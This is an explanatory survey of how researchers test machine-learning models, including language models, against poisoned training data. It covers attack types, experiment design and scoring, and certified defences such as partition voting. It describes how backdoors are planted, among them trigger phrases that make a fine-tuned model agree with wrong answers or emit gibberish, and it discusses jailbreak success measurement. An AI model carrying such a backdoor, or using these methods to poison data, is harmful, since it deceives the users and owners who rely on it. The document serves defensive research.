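# Testing machine-learning models for resistance to poisoned training data

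## What poisoned data is and how a test of its effect works

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known attack to 2006, against a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition systems and language models. A test of a model's resistance measures how much a known quantity of poisoned data changes the model, so the tester has to decide beforehand how to define both the quantity and the change.

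A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output on each example with the desired output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with a label such as "dog". For a language model, it is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, and post-training covers all the steps after pretraining that turn a language model into an assistant or agent. Anyone who can get examples into one of these collections can influence the resulting model without having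 access to the model itself. Each example that person adds or alters is called a poison sample.

### Untargeted poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's performance in general. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 case in which researchers gave a spam filter training messages that were spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then flagged more legitimate mail as spam. Because the damage affects ordinary inputs, an owner who watches the model's accuracy can usually see it. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* that untargeted attacks on modern deep networks often require changes to a large proportion of the training data.

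Targeted poisoning makes a model err on one chosen input or topic without changing how it handles others. The attacker does not have to alter the input when the model is used. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real case in which attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family.

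A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is in the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. Someone fine-tunes a small language model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, a short fixed phrase comes before the question, and the answer given for training agrees with whatever the user suggested. The finished model corrects a user who thinks that the capital of Peru is Quito, unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees.

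A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and later to the model's input, where the trigger is added. A tester can add the trigger to every available input, so one training run can supply hundreds of test cases. Targeted poisoning aimed at a single photograph produces only one success or failure per training run, so a reasonable sample may take a hundred runs.

Researchers do not always distinguish backdoors from targeted poisoning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried to make face recognition systems mistake one person for another. In one version of their attack, which they called a backdoor, the "key" was a photograph of a face, with slight random noise to imitate differences between cameras. Under the definitions above, this is targeted poisoning, because the face produced the error with no signal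 added to it. Their other versions, in which the system identified anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as the target person, were backdoors under those definitions.

Either kind of attack may use clean-label poison, which consists of samples that still look natural and correctly labelled to a person. These samples are harder for a reviewer to catch but usually less effective. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that poison with wrong labels matched or beat clean-label poison with at least 25 times fewer samples, so a test report that omits whether the attacker controlled the labels leaves out a major factor. Testers also need to measure whether the poison looks clean, as Souri and colleagues did by running a human study on their images.

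Ordinary training data also contains accidental errors, such as a wolf labeled as a dog or a web page that gives the wrong year for a battle. Vassilev and colleagues exclude these from their taxonomy, and the distinction between accidental and deliberate errors also matters for measurement. Random errors push a model in many directions and partly cancel, while an attacker can choose samples that all push it the same way. A thousand wrong labels scattered across photos of a hundred people are unlikely to have the same effect as a thousand that all identify one person as another.

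A single sample may not show whether it was poisoned or mislabeled by mistake. Label flipping, the crudest form of poisoning, only makes labels wrong, so one flipped label looks exactly like an honest mistake. Testers therefore make the poisoned samples themselves and keep a list of them. The noise that was already in the data remains in the training data for both the poisoned model and the model they compare it with.

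### The basic experiment

An experiment begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker may know and change. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the whole system: the training data, the architecture (the layout of the model), the training settings and, by Vassilev and colleagues' definition, any defences. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but the test is meant to find the worst case. In a black-box test, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though some attackers may be able to send it queries. Gray-box tests lie in between. Souri and colleagues, for instance, let the attacker see the training set and know the architecture but not the parameters. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker no knowledge of the model or the victim's training data. To ensure this, they split about 600,000 face images into separate sets for training, making poison and testing.

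If a black-box attack fails, a better-informed attacker might still succeed. The owner learns from a successful white-box attack that a weakness exists, but not whether an outsider could find it. Unlike someone attacking a finished model, an attacker who poisons training data has to prepare the poison before the final parameters exist, so even a very well-informed attacker has to guess how training will turn out.

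The tester then fixes how much of the training data is poisoned. The poison count is the number of poison samples or documents, and the poison rate is their share of the training data, measured in samples, documents or tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Because this threat model includes normal behaviour without the trigger, the tester must measure that behaviour as well as the attack's effect.

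Once the budget is fixed, the tester trains two models, one with the poison and one without. The model without it is the matched clean baseline, which has the same architecture, starting parameters, ordinary data and amount of training as the poisoned model. The tester needs this baseline to know how often the unwanted behaviour would have appeared anyway, and how accurate the model would have been if nobody had attacked it.

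One such pair is not enough, because training involves chance and targets differ. A random number generator sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so a different seed (the generator's starting value) gives a different model. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier papers on image classifiers for sometimes using one model initialisation for every experiment or testing against a single target image. They ran 100 trials instead. For each trial, they randomly drew one of ten trained copies of the model, the target image, the class from which the poison would come, and the images to alter.

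Chen and colleagues' 2017 results show that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on which glasses are used as the trigger and who wears them. With 57 poison samples, one pair of glasses gave an attack success rate above 90% and another gave 7.25%. They then replaced edited images with photographs of five friends wearing real glasses. With a pair of sunglasses and 40 poison samples, the attack reached 100% for two of the friends, but for the others it stayed below 100% even with 200 samples. Testing only one friend could therefore have given a perfect success rate or a mediocre one, depending on who was chosen.

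The cost of training large language models limits how often a test can be repeated. Souly and colleagues pretrained models in 24 combinations of size, data volume and poison count, with three seeds each, for a total of 72 models. Three seeds are enough to show that an effect is not a fluke, but too few to reveal much about rare failures. If a backdoor failed to take hold in one training run out of ten, all three runs would still succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³). In their cheaper fine-tuning experiments, they ran five repetitions per setting and highlighted the median.

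The basic experiment also trains the model once on a fixed dataset, so it does not capture attacks on systems that keep updating from new input. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after less than 24 hours of contact with users on Twitter. Vassilev and colleagues count Tay, the VirusTotal case and large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter among the few documented poisonings in the wild. They point out that the attackers in all of these cases targeted systems that kept updating. Such attackers can watch the effect of their poisoned data and try again.

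### Scores and controls

The main score for targeted poisoning and for backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Studies can set their own rules for what counts as success. Chen and colleagues counted a face as recognised only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, as a door lock or a payment app might. That made success harder to achieve than if they had simply used the model's most likely label.

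Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. For untargeted poisoning, it is the main result, and the damage is the drop below the clean baseline. For a backdoor, it measures how well the attack is concealed, since an owner would notice if the model performed badly. In ten repetitions of their single-face attack, Chen and colleagues found clean accuracies between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% for the model without poison, and the attack success rate was 100% every time. Adding more poison could lower clean accuracy, which fell to 95.59% in one setting with 1,154 poison samples. The change in clean accuracy matters more than its level. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a clean accuracy of about 0.88 counts as undisturbed because it was the same before the attack.

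Two papers may use the term "clean accuracy" for different quantities. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and they defined clean accuracy as the share of texts without the trigger in which the model did not switch languages. This measure is narrower than competence, because a model could write worse English than before and still score 100%.

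A model with a high ASR and intact clean accuracy may be reacting to any odd phrase or any pair of glasses rather than to the specific trigger. Chen and colleagues checked for this with a "wrong key". They gave the poisoned model images with a different pattern or different glasses, excluded images of the target person, and counted how often the model named the target. This rate should be 0% for an effective backdoor, and it was in every test. They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this control, so even unsure misidentifications counted.

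Souly and colleagues use near-trigger accuracy. They give the model inputs containing a signal that is similar to the trigger but distinct from it, and measure the share on which the model's behaviour stays unchanged, so a perfect score is 100%. The test is harder when the false signal is more similar to the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* describes a related check in which the input contains only part of the trigger, or a synonym in its place. A poor result on any of these controls means that the attack was imprecise, which is still a problem for the model's owner because people who have never heard of the trigger may set it off by accident.

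Some effects can't be scored as simply present or absent. In their main pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger and scored the output by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For 300 test prompts, they compared the perplexity of the text that the same model wrote with and without the trigger. An increase in perplexity above 50 meant noticeable degradation, and the successful attacks ended above 200. Comparing outputs from the same model isolates the effect of the trigger at the time of use. A matched clean baseline shows whether the same string would also disrupt the output of a model trained without poison.

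Where the unwanted behaviour is a matter of meaning, such as compliance with a harmful request, a person or a second model has to judge each output, and the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the effect as a short formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

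expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% only because the judge errs towards "success" on one system and towards "failure" on the other. The same problem can affect poisoning tests. If a poisoned model writes stranger text than its clean twin, a judge may misread the two at different rates, so testers need to check the judge's accuracy on each model separately.

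### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A company fine-tunes a small language model to sort customer messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". The tester assumes a black-box attacker who can place labelled messages in the training set and wants the model to label urgent messages containing a certain phrase as "not urgent". The attacker's budget is 100 of the set's 20,000 messages. Using all of it gives a poison count of 100 and a poison rate of 0.5% of samples. If the poison messages are three times as long as the others, they make up about 1.5% of tokens, so a poison rate is of little use without its unit.

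The tester runs 100 trials, each with a new seed, a new phrase and a new urgent message. In each trial, the tester trains one poisoned model and one baseline model, whose training data contains 100 ordinary messages in place of the poison.

| Invented result | Poisoned models | Matched clean baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent message with the phrase comes out "not urgent" | 70 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
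| Message with a similar phrase comes out as it did with no phrase | 93 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Accuracy on ordinary messages | 94.1% | 94.3% |

The attack success rate is 70%. Eight of the baselines made the same mistake without any poison in their training data, perhaps because some messages were ambiguous, so the poison accounts for about 62 points. Near-trigger accuracy is 93%, four points below the baselines' figure. Clean accuracy has hardly changed, so the company would see nothing wrong on its usual dashboard.

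How firm is the 70%? For a success rate p over N independent trials, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

With p = 0.7 and N = 100, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 61% to 79%. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. The error margins Schwarzschild and colleagues report for their baseline results agree with this formula; for one attack they give 69.00 ± 4.62 over 100 trials. A test of this size can't reliably distinguish an attack with a 69% success rate from one with a 75% rate.

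The baseline also has a standard error. If the two groups are treated as independent, the standard error of the 62-point difference is about 5.3 points, so the effect is clear. Suppose instead that the poisoned models had failed 12 times and the baselines 8 times. The difference would be 4 points with a standard error of 4.2, and the tester could not tell whether the poison had any effect. Without the baseline, the 12% failure rate would have looked like a modest success for the attacker.

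The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong with backdoors because extra test inputs take so little effort to produce. Suppose the tester trains only ten poisoned models and tries ten messages on each, and the backdoor works on every message in seven models and on none in the other three. The result is again 70 successes in 100, but there are only ten independent trials, one per model, so the standard error is about 14.5 percentage points.

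### One attempt or many

In the example each model had one attempt at each message. A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt differently every time, and a tester may decide to count a case as a success if any one of several attempts works. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

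A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 27.5% over 32 attempts. Over 392 attempts it becomes 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to break its own rules. The paper reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined it and pointed out that the first result used the most promising of 392 responses per prompt, while the rival had only one response. They also took 160 harmful prompts from another study and sent them repeatedly, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. With 50 attempts per prompt at a very random setting, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 31% for one attempt, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss prompts sent to finished models and set aside attacks through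 fine-tuning, but the same arithmetic applies however the model acquired the weakness.

Counting a test as a success if any one of several attempts succeeds raises the measured rate for clean models too. A clean baseline model that shows the unwanted behaviour once in a hundred attempts has about a 27.5% chance of showing it at least once in 32. A tester who reports the 32-attempt rate for the poisoned model without measuring it for the baseline may be describing a model on which the poison had no effect.

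Testers also cannot calculate the many-attempt score from an average success rate, so they have to run the attempts and record each outcome. An average of 1% may mean that every prompt succeeds once in a hundred tries, or that one prompt in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, the score is still 1% after 32 attempts. The right scoring rule depends on the threat model. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so the many-attempt score is appropriate. If an attacker has a single chance to get a forged face past a guarded door, the score should be based on single attempts.

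### Three views of what a test should deliver

Researchers disagree about what these measurements should produce. Some want a proven bound, such as the certified radius, which is the number of training samples that can change while a given prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. Others want standard attacks run under fixed conditions, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. A third group wants tests of the whole path from public web page to deployed model, including the inclusion probability, which is the chance that planted content ends up in the final training data.

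## The view that resistance must be proved

A model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one that someone finds later. This worry is greater for poisoning than for attacks on a finished model, because the tester must train a model for every attempt. A tester might train a few hundred models, but there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to delete ten images from a collection of 60,000, and far more ways to add ten.

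Schwarzschild and colleagues showed how much an attack's success rate can depend on the test settings. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) argues that the danger may still be serious, because current attacks succeed in many settings and stronger ones, adapted to the defence, may follow. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe an "arms race" in which each new defence counters the known attacks and the next attack gets around it, so even the newest defence comes with no guarantee.

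Supporters of proof want a certificate, which is a statement that covers every attack within a given budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A typical certificate guarantees that the model will still classify a particular photograph as a dog, whatever an attacker does to at most 12 training samples.

### Limits on learning from corrupted data

Statisticians reasoned this way about simple estimates long before deep learning. Suppose eleven people report the length of their journey to work as 20, 22, 24 and so on up to 40 minutes. The mean and the median are both 30. If the last person answers 4,000 instead of 40, the mean jumps to 390 and the median stays at 30. An attacker who controlled that one answer could move the mean to any value. To do the same to the median, the attacker would have to control six of the eleven answers. With five, the attacker could move the median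 no further than 20 or 40, which is still a time that an honest person reported.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to drive an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, a single value is enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. For the median, it is about half. The proof covers every possible attack, so nobody has to test the median against particular ones. But the guarantee is narrow, because an attacker with a smaller share of the data can still shift the median by a limited amount.

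Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much corruption a learning algorithm can tolerate. Their attacker has unlimited computing power, can follow everything the algorithm does, and gets to replace each training example with a certain probability. If the learner is to reach an error rate of e, the corruption rate has to stay below

e/(1 + e).

For a target error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%.

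A small case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one kind of input makes up 10% of ordinary data, and the learner has to find out from examples whether its label is A or B. Among 1,000 honest examples, about 100 show this input with the right label. The attacker adds another 100 with the wrong label, so the learner has 100 examples for A and 100 for B, whichever label is right. A learner that must commit to one answer will therefore be wrong on 10% of inputs either when A is right or when B is right. The attacker needed 100 of 1,100 examples, which is 0.1/1.1. Ten times as much data would not help if the attacker supplied the same fraction of it, because the learner would still have as many examples for A as for B.

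Rearranging the formula shows that a corruption rate of 5% forces an error of at least 5.3% on some tasks, and a rate of 20% forces at least 25%. Random label flips impose no such minimum. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy if the flip rate stays clearly below one half. Learners also need more examples as the corruption rate nears the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the rate is Δ below the limit, the number of examples needed includes a term that grows as e/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples that term.

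These limits concern worst-case tasks, but the owner of a particular dataset wants to know about that dataset. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives upper bounds on a model's total test error when an attacker adds poison samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) points out that this guarantee is about average accuracy and assumes the test data and the clean training data come from similar distributions. An owner who knows that at most 10% of predictions are wrong still doesn't know which ones. Levine and Feizi wanted a guarantee for each prediction.

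### A certificate from a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation does for a classifier roughly what the median does for an average. The tester first splits the training data into k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by k and used the remainder as the part number. The result must depend only on the sample itself, because if it depended on the sample's place in a list, one inserted image could move all the later ones into different parts.

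The tester then trains one model on each part alone. To classify an input, the tester runs all k models on it and takes the class that the most models predict.

Inserting or removing a sample changes only one part of the training data, so only one model changes and at most one vote changes. This holds however potent the poison is, even if a single sample completely controls the model for its part and the attacker knows the hash function.

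Take 100 parts and a vote of 62 to 38. The attacker does most damage by turning a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival, which reduces the margin of 24 by two. After 12 such changes the vote is 50 to 50. If the tie rule favours the original winner, the prediction survives and the certified radius is 12. If ties go to the rival, the radius is 11, because 11 changes leave the vote at 51 to 49 and a twelfth could flip it. In general, with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for its closest rival,

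certified radius = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose, and the brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number.

If the 38 losing votes are split between two classes, 20 and 18, the margin is 42 and the radius rises to 21. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models certifies at most 50 changes. With k parts, the radius is therefore at most k/2.

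One change here means one insertion or one removal. An altered sample counts as two changes, since the old version leaves one part and the new version may land in another. A radius of 12 therefore covers 12 added images, 12 deleted ones or 6 altered ones. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, instead count a replaced sample once and don't let the attacker insert or delete samples, so a reader has to convert the radii before comparing the two papers.

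The proof also depends on details that ordinary training code often neglects. The same part of the training data must always produce exactly the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed. They noticed that the code they had adapted rescaled the images in every part with constants calculated from the whole training set, and they replaced these with separate constants for each part. One poisoned sample could have influenced every model through the shared constants, and it would no longer have been true that each change to the data affects at most one vote.

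The certificate also covers backdoors if the tester takes the vote on the input with the trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. A radius for an ordinary photograph does not carry over to the same photograph with a sticker on it, because those models may vote differently when the sticker is there. A tester who doesn't know the trigger must also bound the effect of changes to the input, as Rose and Oprea do.

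### Certified accuracy

A certified radius applies to a single prediction, which may be wrong. If 62 of 100 models classify a dog as a wolf, the radius of 12 guarantees only that poisoning within that radius won't change the wrong answer. For a whole test set, researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a given budget. The curve of certified accuracy against budget starts at the model's accuracy without poison and never rises.

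Suppose a model classifies four of five test images correctly, with radii of 20, 12, 5 and 0, and misclassifies the fifth with a radius of 30. The fifth image doesn't count towards certified accuracy because its classification is wrong, so certified accuracy is 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at budgets from 1 to 5, 40% from 6 to 12, 20% from 13 to 20, and zero above 20.

Levine and Feizi tested their method on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column of the table gives the budget at which the certified accuracy curve passes 50%.

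| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote without poison | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

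When the MNIST training set is split into 3,000 parts, each model learns from about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right on 93% of test images. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. Splitting that training set into 250 parts instead of 50 raises the highest possible radius from 25 to 125, but the individual models become so inaccurate that the voting margins shrink and the typical radius falls from nine to five.

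Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. All the models learn visual features from the complete set of images without labels, and only the labels are split into parts. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote reached 89.02% accuracy without poison, and certified accuracy was above 50% with 392 labels flipped. On the simpler task of telling ones from sevens, certified accuracy was still 95.5% with 5,952 of 13,007 labels flipped. This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's limit, which is for the hardest tasks and for attackers who can also choose the inputs. The strength of a certificate depends heavily on which parts of the data the owner can trust.

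The certified-accuracy curve assumes that the attacker can choose different poison for each test image, using the whole budget each time. Real poison has to work on all the images at once, so true accuracy under a single attack may be much higher than the curve suggests. A tester should also compare the curve with that of a model that learns nothing. A classifier that always predicts "one", regardless of its training data, is immune to poisoning, and on a test set with equal numbers of ones and sevens it has a certified accuracy of 50% at every budget.

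### Bracketing the true minimum

For any prediction there is some smallest number of changes, m, that would flip it. A certified radius r rules out every attack with r changes or fewer, so m must be greater than r. A successful attack with b changes shows that m is at most b. Together,

r < m ≤ b.

Suppose the vote of 62 to 38 has a certified radius of 12, and an attacker flips it with 40 insertions. The smallest number of changes that can flip the vote is then between 13 and 40. If another attack with 30 insertions fails, the range stays the same. A better proof can raise the lower end and a stronger attack can reduce the upper end, so even people who favor proofs have a reason to run attacks. An estimate from influence functions, which approximate a sample's effect without retraining the model, doesn't change either end. Both ends must refer to the same input, the same way of counting changes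 and the same training procedure, so a successful attack on a single ordinary network gives no upper limit for a vote of 100 models.

Suya and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, designed an attack that starts with a complete target model and adds poison until training produces something close to it. For convex losses, where the training error is shaped like a single bowl, they proved that the trained model converges to the target as the number of poison samples grows. They also proved a lower bound on the number of poison samples any attacker would need to reach that target. If the attack uses close to that number, no other attack on the same target can use far fewer. But a different target model might misclassify the same inputs and be easier to reach, so the bound doesn't establish the minimum number of samples needed to cause those errors.

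In a few small cases, researchers have calculated the exact effect of the worst possible attack. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solver keeps track of the best attack found so far and a proven upper limit on what any attack could achieve. When that attack reaches the limit, no stronger attack is possible.

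They tried this on 100 training points and 40 test points, arranged in two interlocking half-moons, using a linear model with nine input features. With a one-hour limit, the solver found the exact worst case only for budgets of fewer than six flipped labels. For larger budgets it still gave a valid upper bound on the worst case, but the true value could be lower. The result holds only for one random seed and one order of the training data. This is far from a useful test of a modern network, but it lets a researcher check how far a standard attack falls short of the best possible one.

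### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A certified radius may be small because the proof is weak, or because no defence could protect the task much better. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a way to tell which. The conjecture is that if the most efficient possible learner needs n clean samples to get a given prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poison samples in a training set of size N, up to a constant factor.

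Under the conjecture, a model trained on 50,000 samples to do a task that takes 500 to learn would tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned samples. With 100 poisoned samples, a random draw of 500 contains one on average, so a learner can no longer count on finding enough clean data to learn the task. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove samples.

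Wang and colleagues proved the rule for three idealised tasks. In one, the learner has to memorise unrelated labels for m different inputs. It needs a number of samples proportional to m, because nothing it learns about one input helps with another. An attacker can spoil the answer for one input by corrupting only the samples that show it, about 1/m of the data. In another task, the learner can already sort inputs into groups and lacks only the names of the groups. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points. The rule remains a conjecture for other tasks.

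If it is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. The tester can split N training samples into N/n parts of n samples each, just enough for every model to learn the task, and the vote will then tolerate a number of changes proportional to N/n. To tolerate more changes, the tester needs models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically varied copies of the images. On CIFAR-10 their models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so they could double the number of parts, which roughly doubled the number of changes the vote was certified to tolerate. On GTSRB that number more than tripled.

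Wang and colleagues also examined an apparent counterexample. Nearest-neighbour defences, which label an image from similar training images, had tolerated much more poison than partition voting when the required accuracy was low. Those defences compared images by hand-designed features, which are efficient when data are scarce. When Wang and colleagues gave the voting models the same features, the advantage largely disappeared.

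*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that the conjecture overestimates the threat of untargeted poisoning. Each test input may have its own lethal dose, but an untargeted attack has to spoil many predictions with a single poisoned training set, and the samples that spoil one prediction may not affect another. The objection does not apply to targeted attacks. The unknown constant matters in both cases, since an owner would care a great deal whether "about 100" means 20 or 500.

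### Certificates for ordinary training

Partition voting certifies a committee of models, which most owners never planned to build. In their 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues certify a single model trained in the usual way. They track a range for every parameter. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and a clean training step would raise it to 0.60. If poison in the batch (the group of samples used for that step) could make the result anything from 0.58 to 0.63, that interval becomes the parameter's range. The next step must allow for new poison and for every starting value in the range, so the uncertainty accumulates. At the end, the ranges form a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced. If all the models in the box give an input the same label, the tester has a certificate for that input.

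The method works for poisoned inputs, poisoned labels and backdoors, and typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. But the ranges it computes for the model's parameters also include many models that no attacker could produce, because it assumes the worst poison for each parameter separately, although no single set of samples is the worst for all of them. The ranges grow quickly in deep networks and are especially loose for tasks with many classes. To get a useful result, the tester often has to train with larger batches or for fewer rounds than usual.

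Sosnin and colleagues applied it to a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They first trained the network without one rare disease, then fine-tuned its last layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. When the attacker could only change labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch were wrong, a fifth of the scans with the disease. This budget is for each batch, so it isn't comparable with a budget for the whole dataset. The backdoor certificates were much weaker. Even with no poisoned data, allowing changes of 0.009 to the pixels of the test images pushed certified accuracy below 50%, because the trained network was already so sensitive to its input.

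Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with a vote of 3,000 models on MNIST with flipped labels, and theirs did not certify more at any budget. Earlier methods of this type certified an accuracy of 0% on the tiny datasets in the 2026 paper, which attributes this to the small number of training samples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) uses the same approach to certify privacy and unlearning, the removal of a sample's influence from a trained model.

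Rose and Oprea also use voting, but they train each model on a random draw from the training set and add random noise to the images in that draw. Most poison samples fall outside any given draw, and the noise weakens those that remain. Their certificates are statistical, with a stated error probability of 0.1%. For telling ones from sevens, they report a certified accuracy of over 45% against backdoors when the attacker controls 2% of the training set, about 260 images. An earlier method that added noise without random draws could certify almost nothing when the attacker controlled more than 0.5%.

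That 45% is a clear improvement on the earlier method, but it is slightly below the score of a classifier that always predicts "one". The attacker is also weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit on changes to each image is equivalent to turning one black pixel white. In a related experiment on all ten digits, without a trigger, doubling the limit on each image removed nearly all the advantage over a vote without added noise.

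### Cost, accuracy and scale

The most obvious objection to these methods is the computing resources they need, though training for partition voting takes less computation than the number of models suggests, because each sample goes to only one of them. Levine and Feizi's 3,000 MNIST models took 0.27 minutes each to train, or about 13.5 hours in total on one graphics processor, and an owner can train them in parallel. The lasting burden is storing all 3,000 models and running them for every prediction. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and they name this as a limitation of their method.

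The loss of accuracy is harder to accept. A vote that gets 70% of CIFAR-10 images right is much less accurate than one model trained on all the data could be, and few owners would give up so much to guard against an attack that may never come. Defenders of certificates reply that the loss is shrinking. *Finite Aggregation* uses each sample in several models in a controlled way to get larger certificates, and Wang and colleagues doubled and tripled the budgets without reducing accuracy. The loss is already small where an owner can trust the images and doubts only the labels, as with labels from hired annotators.

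The certified radii look small. Nine changes to CIFAR-10 amount to four altered photographs out of 50,000. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds, the radii are small partly because of the task, and an owner who rejects the certificate would find no fundamentally better defence. A small radius is also not evidence that the model is weak, because it marks only how far the proof reaches. The smallest real attack that succeeds may need a hundred times as many samples. Still, a certificate for nine changes is of little practical use if an attacker could easily add a thousand.

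Large language models are the hardest to certify. Splitting the training data into k parts can guarantee resistance to at most k/2 changes, so protecting against 1,000 planted documents would take at least 2,000 separately pretrained models, each using one two-thousandth of the text. None of the methods above has certified the pretraining of a large language model.

Certificates have begun to cover later stages of training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses generated text, which is a sequence of tokens instead of one label. It reports certificates for an agent's tool calls (its requests to other software) with 0.5% of the data poisoned. In another setting, over 90% of outputs kept their guarantee of validity for more than 20 tokens against an attacker who could change nine training examples. The paper also finds supervised fine-tuning,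 which trains on example answers, much more secure than direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Because certificates are lower bounds on resistance, some of that difference could come from a tighter proof for one method.

A certificate for fine-tuning data also does not cover anything that happened before fine-tuning. If all the voting models start from the same pretrained parameters, poison from pretraining reaches all of them, and the vote does not protect against it.

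## The view that standard attacks should be the measure

The owner of an ordinary image classifier will usually find no useful certificate for it, because the proofs apply to committees of models, to small networks or to very limited attackers. Researchers who favour benchmarks train the owner's existing model on data poisoned by well-known attacks and count how often the attacks succeed. The benchmark consists of those attacks and the published datasets, training settings and scoring rules. Testers do not have to redesign the model or prove anything about its training, so they can run the benchmark on any classifier they have enough compute to train repeatedly.

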